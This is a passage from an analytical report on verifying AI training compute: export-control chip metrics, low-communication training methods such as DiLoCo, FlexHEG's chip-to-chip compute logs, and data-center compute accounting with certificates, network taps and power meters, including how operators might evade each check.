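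The Bureau acknowledges the difference between these measures, telling one commenter that the new controls measure the performance of a single chip, while an older formula for computers measures the aggregate performance of several. Another commenter raised a problem with the separate controls on supercomputers in China. A machine could be below the threshold when it is sold, and its operator could quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. An exporter can't detect this by checking the order.

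Policy has since moved away from both criteria. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. The H200 has the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and the same 16-bit speed as the H100.

### Training over slow links

Link speed is a useful proxy for cluster size because ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step. The 140 gigabytes of gradients in the earlier example take about three seconds to send at 400 Gbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s they would take about three hours, which is too long to wait after a training step of a few seconds.

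Low-communication training weakens the proxy because the groups of chips exchange data less often. If they do so only every 500 steps, the three hours average out to 22 seconds per step. Compressing the data reduces this further, and the chips can keep training during the transfer.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately on its own share of the data for several hundred steps. Each group then shares the changes in its weights. The software averages these changes, uses the average to update the common copy, and sends that copy to all the groups for the next round. Chips within a group still exchange data at every step, so they need fast links to one another.

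Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo (2025) reduced the required bandwidth by about a factor of a hundred with three changes. The groups exchange one portion of the model at a time instead of everything at once, which lowers the peak load on the network. They continue to train during the exchange, and they send the differences as 4-bit numbers.

Both methods still make all the groups wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2026, lets each group send updates to a central synchroniser at its own pace. The synchroniser continues once enough updates have arrived, so a group that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the others. Google DeepMind used it to train a model across four regions of the United States.

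Covenant-72B (2026) used a related method over the public internet. Participants supplied their own chips and could join or leave during the run without prior approval from a central organisation. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

| Experiment | Parameters | Communication between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | every 500 steps | similar to standard training |
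| OpenDiLoCo, an independent version (2024) | 1.1 billion | every 125 steps | slightly worse, with a larger loss at 500 steps |
| Streaming DiLoCo | up to 4 billion | about 100 times less bandwidth | similar to standard training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 2 to 5 Gbit/s between regions | similar benchmark scores |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | public internet | competitive with models trained centrally on similar computation |

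Scher and Thiergart, who review the first two experiments, think exchanges can probably be made a hundred times less frequent. They also cite a compression method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the results. But that test involved fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that multiplying the two savings together is a rough guess. The later experiments make the guess look more reasonable, since Streaming DiLoCo combined infrequent exchanges with compression.

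None of these runs was close to the frontier in scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, around a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much. Losses that are too small to notice with a few groups and a small model could grow when hundreds of groups train a very large one, and the published experiments don't show how much.

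Still, the models in these experiments grew from 150 million parameters in 2023 to 72 billion in 2026, almost a factor of 500. Training Covenant-72B took far more computation than the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and about half the amount at which the treaty would ban a run. Low-communication training is therefore already large enough to matter for limits that strict. Rahman (2026) examines more generally how such training could undermine agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters.

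### What a fixed set still limits

Whether a fixed set limits the size of a training run now depends mostly on the speed of its outside connection. Ordinary network cables carry at least 1 Gbit/s, while under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, pods training a 405-billion-parameter model would need only about 105 Mbit/s each. A fixed set that blocks NVLink and other fast links but leaves ordinary connections open would therefore probably not stop a patient developer from training one model across many sets.

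The legal thresholds are even looser. The lowest is the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s, and Decoupled DiLoCo's connections run at only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The treaty still covers such a network through a separate test for shared workloads. That test is sensible, but a link meter isn't enough to apply it, because someone has to find out what the traffic is for.

A fixed set still limits model size somewhat, even when ordinary connections are open. In DiLoCo and its successors, each group holds a complete copy of the model, so the model must fit in the set's memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a set of 16 H100s has room for about 80 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results, and a set of 128 has room for about 640 billion. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would be slightly too large for the larger set at that size per parameter, though engineers can store some of the numbers in fewer bytes.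 A developer could try to spread one copy over several sets, but data passing between layers in different sets would then have to cross the slow links for every token.

A limit near 1 Mbit/s is much harder to get around. The low-communication training that Scher and Thiergart imagined would need about a hundred times that bandwidth, and they think further progress is unlikely to make gradients as compact to send as text. They also believe that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, which would allow a tighter limit because a pod could serve the same number of users with less than a tenth of the bandwidth. However, the pods could do little except process text, and inspectors would have to keep checking for hidden connections.

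So a fixed set of chips can support the looser caps on operations only if almost no data leaves it. Those caps come from the earlier calculation, in which no run could use more than 1,000 of 100,000 chips. But most owners want their chips to load new models, handle images and exchange files with the outside world. For them, a regulator would have to leave the slower links open and track the computation that passes over them.

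## Compute counts passed from chip to chip

A chip could attach a signed record to any data it sends, stating how much computation went into producing that data. The receiving chip would combine this record with its own and pass the result on. The finished weights of a trained model would then come with a total for all the chips that helped produce them, regardless of how the owner had connected those chips or what the owner said they were for.

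The most detailed design of this kind is part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview, Petrie and Aarne cover the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers treaties between states. The counting idea appeared slightly earlier in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which described "receipts" that processors pass along with each intermediate result. An inspector could trace these receipts back to the random numbers from which training began.

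### The guarantee processor and the interlock

FlexHEG adds two main parts to an AI chip, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sets up encrypted links between chips and can sign statements about the work its own chip does. It is much simpler than a GPU, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing a chipmaker's secrets, so rival governments could examine it more easily. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. It either shows signs of tampering afterwards or responds to tampering at once, for example by wiping the keys or disabling the chip.

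To count other chips' work, the guarantee processor also needs access to everything that enters and leaves its chip. For this, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. The interlock lets the guarantee processor follow the data between chips while treating the chip largely as a black box.

An interlock has to keep up with the traffic on its path. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock on the network card because it handles the slowest of these flows and data centers can replace it without redesigning the chip. *SADRA* (2026), a paper on access control in data centers, explains that programmable network cards can check every remote request while keeping their security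 logic out of reach of the server's software. Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField cards already work this way.

Data can also leave a modern server by routes other than the network card. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, each tray of chips has NVLink connections to the rest of the rack, network cards that lead to other racks, and a separate network for storage and the internet. Chips could pass results to each other over NVLink, bypassing the card. The enclosure would probably have to cover the whole rack, with an interlock at every exit, and the system would then count the rack's 72 chips as one.

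### The counting algorithm

The algorithm assumes that each interlock has an up-to-date count of the operations its own chip has performed since it was switched on. It then works as follows:

1. The owner switches the chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again. No results from earlier work remain on the chip.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
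3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists session IDs, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock copies any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

When chip i receives data from chip j, its interlock applies this rule to every session s:

L_i(s) = max(L_i(s), L_j(s))

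The total compute behind the data on chip i is the sum of the counts in its log, Σ_s L_i(s). Vector clocks in distributed systems use the same rule to record which events could have affected which others.

Petrie and Aarne use a small example to explain why the log needs a separate count for every chip. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, so the true total is 3,000.

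| Event | With one running total | With a count for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

With one running total, chip A counts its own 2,000 operations twice. The error would grow quickly in a real cluster, where chips exchange data at every step. If two chips each performed one operation and then only swapped totals and added them, each total would exceed 10^25 after 84 exchanges. Keeping the higher of the two totals instead of adding them would give the right answer in the example, but it fails when chips work in parallel. If A and B each perform 2,000 operations before their first exchange, the higher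 total is 2,000, but the true total is 4,000.

The logs differ between the two projects that had identical per-chip meter readings, in which 10,000 chips each perform about 10^21 FLOP in a month. If all the chips train one model, gradient averaging carries every chip's count to all the others, so each log lists 10,000 sessions and a total of about 10^25 FLOP. If 100 groups train separate models and have no contact, each log lists 100 sessions and a total of about 10^23 FLOP. A ring of chips is no longer a problem either, because the counts travel around it with the gradients. The owner's software can't leave chips out, since the interlocks forward the counts.

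The count also carries over when a run stops and resumes on other machines. When weights leave the system, the interlock signs a certificate containing the full log. Someone who later combines two sets of weights can find the sessions that appear in both logs and count them once. In the earlier example of a merged model, a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and 10^24 to fine-tune each of two copies. The combined total would be 8 × 10^24, because the base model's sessions appear in both copies' logs and are counted once.

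Chips often start sending a message before they have finished computing its contents, so the log at the front may omit some of the work that produced the end. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the sender's count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip used up the allowance. Incoming data would wait in the interlock until the transmission ended. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, an allowance of one second's work for each of 10,000 chips would add 4 × 10^18 FLOP in total, which is negligible next to 10^25 FLOP.

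With a trusted total, the guarantee processors could also enforce a limit by refusing to let a chip combine results if the combined count would exceed it. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that would give trusted owners a higher limit. The processors could also replace the full list of counts with a signed statement that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. A rival government would then learn that the developer had complied, but not how it had trained the model.

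### Thirty megabytes for a million chips

Each log entry needs one bit to show whether it refers to a chip or to outside data, 16 bytes for the session ID, and 12 bytes for the count. The log for a million chips therefore takes up about 30 megabytes. Twelve bytes are enough for the count because an H100 would need about six million years to reach the highest number they can store.

Recording the whole computation would take far more space than logging counts. Petrie and Aarne also consider logging a compute graph, which lists every operation and the data it used. They estimate that a chip runs perhaps ten kernels per second (small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) and that describing each kernel takes a kilobyte. With 100,000 chips, the graph would grow by a gigabyte per second and reach 2.6 petabytes over a 30-day run, compared with 2.8 megabytes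 for the log of counts.

The figure of ten kernels per second looks low, because an H100 running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second can multiply two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns in about three milliseconds. The real graph could therefore be many times larger. A graph would allow other checks, such as whether the developer used reinforcement learning, but the chips would have to analyse it piece by piece. The log of counts is small enough for every interlock to keep a complete copy.

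Sending the log is harder than storing it. Petrie and Aarne compare the 30 megabytes with the gigabytes of data that chips typically exchange, but the chips may send those gigabytes in many small pieces. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is trained by groups of 100 chips. Each chip has 1.4 gigabytes of gradients to average with its counterparts in the other groups, and in a ring it cuts them into as many pieces as there are groups:

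| Chips | Groups | Size of each piece | Size of the log | Log as a share of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 14 MB | 0.28 MB | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 MB | 28 MB | 20,000% |

Attaching the full log to every piece would add little overhead for 10,000 chips but would be impossible for a million. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as an option, that intermediate devices could summarise the counts of a group of chips. The largest clusters would probably need this, or some way to send one log for many pieces.

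Restarts also make the log longer. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. If every chip began a new session after every interruption, the final log would have about 7.5 million entries and take up around 210 megabytes. That is still easy to store, though a long project would need some way to condense old sessions.

### Data from outside

The count starts at zero after a reset, so an owner could try to use a reset to hide earlier computation. The owner would train a model on one set of chips, disguise the weights as training text, and load them onto freshly reset chips. The second set's logs would then record only the computation done after the transfer.

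Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to prevent this. In both, the interlock hashes all data that arrives without a valid log, and records the hash and the amount of data as a new entry.

In an audit, a trusted party inspects the dataset, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources, and signs a statement that the data with this hash was written by people. Random sampling should be good at detecting hidden weights. At 17 bits per token, 25 trillion tokens take up about 53 terabytes, and the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 0.26% of that. If weights don't resemble text, an auditor who checked 1,000 random excerpts would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that contained weights. Text written by another model is much harder to detect. A developer could generate it on chips without interlocks and claim it was scraped from the web, and the total would then omit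 the computation used to generate it.

With an enforced delay, nobody has to look at the data. The owner only has to show that the hash has existed for the required time, using a statement from an auditor or an entry in a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop two clusters from secretly working on the same model at the same time. An interlock with a large enough buffer could impose that delay by holding the data back. The delay would have to last months to stop an owner from continuing an old run as a "new" one.

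Their example is a system that halts each workload at 10^26 FLOP and makes outside data wait for three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This is slightly wrong, because ten segments of 10^26 FLOP have only nine gaps between them, so the total is 27 months of waiting plus computing time. With 100,000 H100s each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a segment would take 29 days, so the whole run would last about three years, compared with nine and a half months without the waits.

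That delay is a serious obstacle for anyone in a hurry, and methods would improve in the meantime. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the draft treaty's commentary suggests, 27 months of progress would cut it by a factor of about 12. A fresh run of 10^26 FLOP might then do about as well as the developer's pieced-together run. But the owner could use the chips to train about three other models while each one waited, so the delay limits the size of one model and has little effect on how much training the owner does overall.

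Neither method suits a chip that answers users' questions, since users won't wait three months or submit their questions to an auditor. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and record the running total. But by Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s could read about 85 kilobytes of text per second, or 660 gigabytes in three months. That is more than four times the size of the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. An allowance large enough for a chat service is therefore far too large for chips that train models, and the rules would have to treat the two uses differently.

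### An upper bound that can be far too high

The log records all the computation that could have influenced a result, which may be much more than the computation that did. In the earlier formula for the total, the indicator u was 1 if a piece of work contributed to run r. The log replaces it with an indicator v, which is 1 if any chain of messages led from that work to the run:

C(r) ≤ Σ_i Σ_t w(i, t) × v(i, t, r) ≤ Σ_i Σ_t w(i, t)

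The sum on the right counts all the work done by all the chips, and simple per-chip caps have to rely on it. The log can give a smaller bound, but how much smaller depends on how strictly the owner keeps different jobs separate.

Suppose the 100 groups of 100 chips that train separate models each report their error rate every hour to one chip, which replies to all of them with an instruction to continue or stop. Each message contains only a few bytes of data besides the full log it carries. After the first round of replies, every log lists all 10,000 chips. At the end of the month, each of the 100 models has a count of about 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^23, so all 100 appear to have reached the European threshold.

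Shared data has the same effect. If a company uses a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to select training text for a small email filter, the filter's log will include all 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the earlier example of a project with a private teacher model, the European Commission's cumulative method gave 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The log would give at least 46.5 × 10^24, because the history of every text the teacher wrote includes the teacher's training. Within a large AI company, where models write data for other models and grade their answers, most new models could eventually have a count above the threshold.

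For a ban, overcounting at least errs on the safe side. Owners can also avoid much of it by resetting chips between jobs and cutting the links between unrelated projects, which they have good reason to do because it lowers the totals in their logs. Cloud providers already separate their customers for privacy. If a law counts only some kinds of work, someone would have to remove the rest from the log, and to do that they would need to know what each session was for.

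The log can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that it may leave out work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to write good reasoning for training. Suppose 100 chips each try to solve a problem, and only the one that succeeds sends its answer. The model trained on that answer benefits from 100 attempts, but its log includes only one. The gap is fairly narrow, because a chip that reports its failure also sends its log. But the European rules count discarded samples, so an owner would have a reason to set up the work so that failed chips send nothing.

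### How one failure changes the total

The total is a reliable upper bound only if every contributing chip has an interlock, the links between interlocks are authenticated, the local meters are accurate, and the enclosures are intact. Some failures barely affect the count, while others remove almost all of it. The table assumes that 10,000 chips train one model with 10^25 FLOP.

| Failure | Total in the log |
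|---|---|
| One chip's meter stays at zero | lower by 10^21, or 0.01% |
| A firmware flaw makes every meter read half | 5 × 10^24 |
| One compromised processor joins two halves of the cluster and deletes the other half's entries | 5 × 10^24 in each half |
| One compromised processor exports the final weights with only its own count | 10^21 |
| One compromised processor invents a huge count for another chip | too high on every chip that receives it |

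The last failure could be used for sabotage. Interlocks always keep the higher count, so a false high count would spread permanently through the cluster, and chips that enforce a limit would stop working. Each source could sign its own count so that others couldn't forge it, but a compromised processor could still leave entries out.

*Chips without interlocks.* Results computed on chips without interlocks are outside data and bring the same difficulties. A similar problem arises even in an honest data center when an ordinary processor rearranges a saved checkpoint for a different number of chips. The file then no longer matches its certificate, so ordinary processors would need interlocks too. Once weights leave the system unencrypted, anyone can train them further or merge them with others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers the gain from this unlikely to exceed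 that from another tenfold increase in computation, and proposes stricter thresholds for weights that leave.

According to the overview, a different loophole is harder to close. A developer could train several expert models separately, each below the limit, then connect them so that each question goes to the most suitable one. The experts hardly communicate, so each one's log would be correct but would not reveal the larger system. Smaller experts should make the combined system weaker, which limits the damage. Regulators could also ask developers to report basic facts about each run, then look for large numbers of similar runs.

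The encrypted clusters described earlier would authenticate all traffic between chips. If the hardware is too slow for that, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender sign only some blocks of data, chosen by a secret random sequence, and that the receiver check a smaller random selection of those. The sender would always sign the blocks containing the compute log. The rest of the data would no longer be confidential, and an attacker who changed only a little of it might escape detection.

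The interlock could take its local count from the chip's performance counters, the kernels sent to the chip, or power use. If the owner has to declare each operation, the guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to be at least as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. Recomputing can show that the declared operations took place as described but can't detect undeclared ones, which unexplained power use might reveal.

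*Enclosures.* Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive cases for small cryptographic processors for decades. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and needs very fast connections. A larger enclosure is also hard to keep closed when chips inside it break. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. They argue that the system only has to make cheating cost more than it is worth, and that nobody could tamper with a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed.

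That argument is convincing for licences and caps, but it is weaker for counts passed between chips, as it is for fixed sets. As the table shows, one compromised processor in the right place can hide most of a training run, and an owner could plausibly report one device as lost or broken. Random inspections are also unlikely to find one device among 10,000. An inspector could focus on the devices that export weights or connect separate clusters, but would first have to identify them.

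Dalrymple originally envisioned a device that enforced agreed rules by itself, so that no authority had to know who owned it or where it was. The 2025 overview concludes that early versions can't achieve this, because the hardware won't be trustworthy enough without occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. In the counting algorithm, the guarantee processors add up the numbers together, without a central organisation. Everyone still has to trust the people who design, manufacture and inspect the processors, and those who can change their firmware.

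Petrie and Aarne would divide that trust among several parties. Each device could contain guarantee processors from three different manufacturers and act on the majority result, and a firmware update could require signatures from several governments. Such an update could redefine what the devices count, so the right to sign it would be as valuable as the power to set the threshold.

### Progress by late 2026

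In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 reports mention a prototype that measures power use at high resolution. Petrie and Aarne describe the counting algorithm as a sketch. They list verifying the number of FLOP that went into an output among the simpler checks that researchers still have to develop.

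Their plan for a full system would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Its separate estimates for the enclosure, guarantee processor, compute graph and some basic checks add up to roughly 40 to 80 person-years of work. They wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for the rest of the decade, and thought it would take two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit to existing machines. Counting from April 2025, that means 2027 to 2029.

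Petrie's next paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, improved the means of stopping a chip but did not address counting. Other researchers have begun to doubt that rival states could ever trust the same processor. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (April 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cited a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, attackers could alter the doping of a few transistors or swap the piece of silicon inside the package, and no update could repair the damage. Cankaya and colleagues instead specify a device that records traffic at the edge of a data center and contains no processor that both sides must trust. They expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration model in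 a few months.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya advises the field to "strongly" reduce its efforts to build processors that two rival states can trust. The paper notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried to build mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya also expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would not be enough to catch a country that secretly develops or deploys AI. These totals reveal little about compliance with more specific rules, such as a ban on certain uses.

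The doubts about trusted processors are well founded, and they apply to FlexHEG more than to most proposals because its count depends on so many of them. The objection to relying on totals is weaker for the European and Californian thresholds, which are defined in FLOP. Those laws also deal with companies, which are less able than states to break into an enclosure and have more reason to fear whistleblowers. But as the FlexHEG overview concedes, simpler methods may be enough where the parties trust each other sufficiently. A government that regulates its own companies can ask a cloud provider for records or send an inspector, and may not need chips that pass counts to one another.

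## Accounting for every chip-hour in a data center

A data center operator already keeps many of the records a regulator would ask for. The job scheduler logs which servers each job used, who submitted it, and when it started and stopped. The billing system calculates charges from those hours, and electricity meters show how much power the building drew.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers compile reports from such records. A provider would calculate the computation in each job by the same hardware method that the European Commission allows, add up each customer's jobs, and check the result against the chip-hours billed. It would send the totals to the US Commerce Department or to accredited auditors twice a year.

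Unlike any chip's counter, these records show which chips worked on the same job. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the scheduler's log would have one entry for the single large run but a hundred for the separate models. A truthful log would therefore supply much of the indicator u that was missing from the sum of the chips' work.

But the operator controls the log. The scheduler assigns servers the same way whether a job trains a model or answers questions, and the job's label can be whatever the user typed. The operator could therefore log a job under a false description, such as "inference" for a training run, and the chip-hours, power and bills would still agree. Independent customers make bills harder to falsify because they object to paying for hours they did not use. But a developer that trains on its own chips has no independent customer to check the bills.

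Readings from inside the chips have the same weakness, because they pass through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent a GPU's reports of its power use and clock speed, or replay reports from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

### A sum that has to balance

In compute accounting, an inspector checks the operator's declarations against the capacity of the chips. As Baker and colleagues set it out, the inspector has to confirm that every declared job took place as described, and that the declared jobs together account for nearly all the chips' work. An inspector who checked only the declared jobs would miss any job that nobody declared. An inspector who checked only the total would miss invented jobs that filled the gap. With both checks:

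hidden computation ≤ total computation of the chips − verified declared computation

If verified work accounts for all of the chips' time, none was left for a forbidden run, so the inspector can rule one out without searching for it or knowing what it would look like. Scher and Thiergart rated the method's feasibility as medium and thought it could be ready in under a year. It applies only to data centers the inspector knows about.

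Inspectors could in principle account for an ingredient of AI other than computation. Baker and colleagues prefer computation because AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Electricity also leaves a large physical trace, but so many other activities use it that inspectors would have to investigate many unrelated to AI. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they fit on a disk. Some data centers use large amounts of cooling water and others hardly any.

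How closely the sum has to balance depends on the size of the data center. If 100,000 chips each run at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An unexplained 5% of that is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough for a model above the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector has to explain all but 3.2% of the work. The table gives the largest unexplained share that would still rule out a run of each size:

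| Chips, over 90 days | Total work (FLOP) | Run of 10^24 | Run of 10^25 | Run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2% | 32% | out of reach |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

In practice the margin would have to be smaller still. A hidden run can last longer than 90 days, and over a full year the margin on 100,000 chips would have to stay below 0.8%. The hidden run may also be more efficient than the declared work. If the margin is measured in chip-hours and the hidden run reaches half of an H100's peak speed, the 90-day margin falls from 3.2% to 2.6%. An operator could also split the hidden run between undeclared jobs and falsely declared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check.

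They describe several kinds of evidence that an inspector could use, each of which requires trust in something different:

| Evidence | What the inspector receives | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | signed statements from the chips about the code and data they ran | the chips' designer and manufacturer, and whoever signs the firmware |
| Network taps | samples or hashes of the traffic between machines | the taps, and physical checks for other connections |
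| Analog sensors | readings of power or current | the sensors and their seals, and a model of how power relates to work |
| Partial re-execution | the code, data and saved weights | the computers that repeat the work, and the tests for forged records |

### Certificates signed by the chips

To get a workload certificate, the operator loads each job with a declaration of whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Software enforced by secure boot compares the declaration with the code and the data moving through the chip, then signs a certificate. For a trained model, the certificate would identify the code and data that produced the weights. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source project that has built a limited version of this.

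The software has to examine what happens inside the cluster, because an operator could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, since the operator may hide which numbers are weights and which are data.

An operator could also show the inspector only the harmless certificates and delete the rest. To prevent this, each chip could count the certificates it has issued, in storage the owner can't edit. Each certificate could also state how many GPU-hours it covers, so that an operator who deleted some could no longer account for all the chips' time. Or the chips could be made to slow down unless they receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

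Chips without the required software could also join a cluster and exchange data that nobody logs. To prevent this, the other chips would have to check any chip's credentials before working with it, much as guarantee processors do in an encrypted cluster.

An attacker who had to break into chips one at a time would need false certificates from about 3,200 of the 100,000 chips to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That makes certificates harder to defeat than counts passed between chips, where one compromised processor can hide most of a run. But an attacker who found a flaw in the design could use it on every chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Some hardware flaws have no software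 fix, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Taps on the network

A network tap is a separate device that copies data travelling over a cable. The inspector can install taps on existing machines and doesn't have to rely on the AI chips' own reports.

A tap would be most useful between individual chips, but those links carry about a terabyte per second and use proprietary designs. Taps between servers are more practical. Even there, traffic of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the taps could store only random samples.

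In the protocol Baker and colleagues sketch, the samples include both data and the small programs sent to each chip. The inspector re-runs some of these programs to confirm what their instructions do, then checks whether all the samples fit the declared job. Nobody yet knows how to do this last step reliably. Encryption is another obstacle, because a tap on an encrypted link records only scrambled data. The operator would have to share the keys with computers that both sides supervise, or leave the links unencrypted.

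A tap that can also send data could test directly for hidden work by filling most of a cluster's memory with random numbers and then requesting them back. A cluster that returned them all would have had little memory left for another model's weights at that moment.

Cankaya and colleagues specify a device for the edge of a data center, where it avoids the fast internal links. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared job turns those inputs into those outputs.

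A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that the hashes contain no trade secrets. The device also rewrites details such as packet timing and spare header fields, where an operator could hide a message. This requires random numbers that neither side can choose, which the two sides generate together with a coin-flip protocol. Both sides still have to monitor the building for other ways data could leave.

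If a fraction q of the records is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 0.1% false records, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection, however much traffic there is. But a trained model is small compared with a data center's traffic. A fully used 100 Gbit/s link carries about 32 petabytes in 30 days, and the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, or about 0.0004% of that traffic. If all records are the same size, an inspector would need about 750,000 checks for the same 96% chance of finding a record that contains some of the weights.

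The design is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building, but it doesn't prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the internal network to observe the computation. A threshold on training compute would therefore need those taps or another source of evidence.

### Power, efficiency and duplicated work

An electricity meter on each server can show when its chips were active, which is enough to count chip-hours. The inspector would need seals and cameras to detect tampering, and would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Estimating computation from chip-hours is much harder, because a chip's utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%.

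One approach is to calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Suppose the inspector assumes that no one can exceed 40%, but the operator reaches 45%. The declared work then needs only eight-ninths of the chip-hours credited to it. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, the operator could use the remaining ninth to train a model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and the accounts would still balance. An honest operator that reaches only 35% would be unable to account for 12.5% of its chip-hours.

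To stay within the 3.2% margin, the inspector's estimate would have to be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points of utilisation. That would be hard to achieve, given that Meta reported the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling each workload better and giving technical help to operators who can't reach the assumed efficiency.

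An inspector could also estimate a chip's operations by multiplying the energy it used by the number of operations it performs per joule, then compare the estimate with the declared operations. But operations per joule vary with the number format, temperature, clock speed and amount of data the chip moves. The same energy could have powered different kinds and amounts of work, so a meter reading can at best narrow the work down to a list of possible jobs.

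Recomputation, which engineers use to save memory, complicates this comparison. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who credited only the declared operations would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, even though the operator hadn't cheated. If the inspector always allowed for 50% more, an operator who didn't recompute could declare the same run and hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP of other work.

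Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of operations performed to operations the model needs. The strictest cap, 1, forbids recomputation. It would make training considerably less efficient but have little effect on inference, which normally doesn't repeat operations. A looser cap of 4/3 would allow the full recomputation described earlier. If the operator of 100,000 chips then did no recomputation, a quarter of the total, about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could go to a hidden run.

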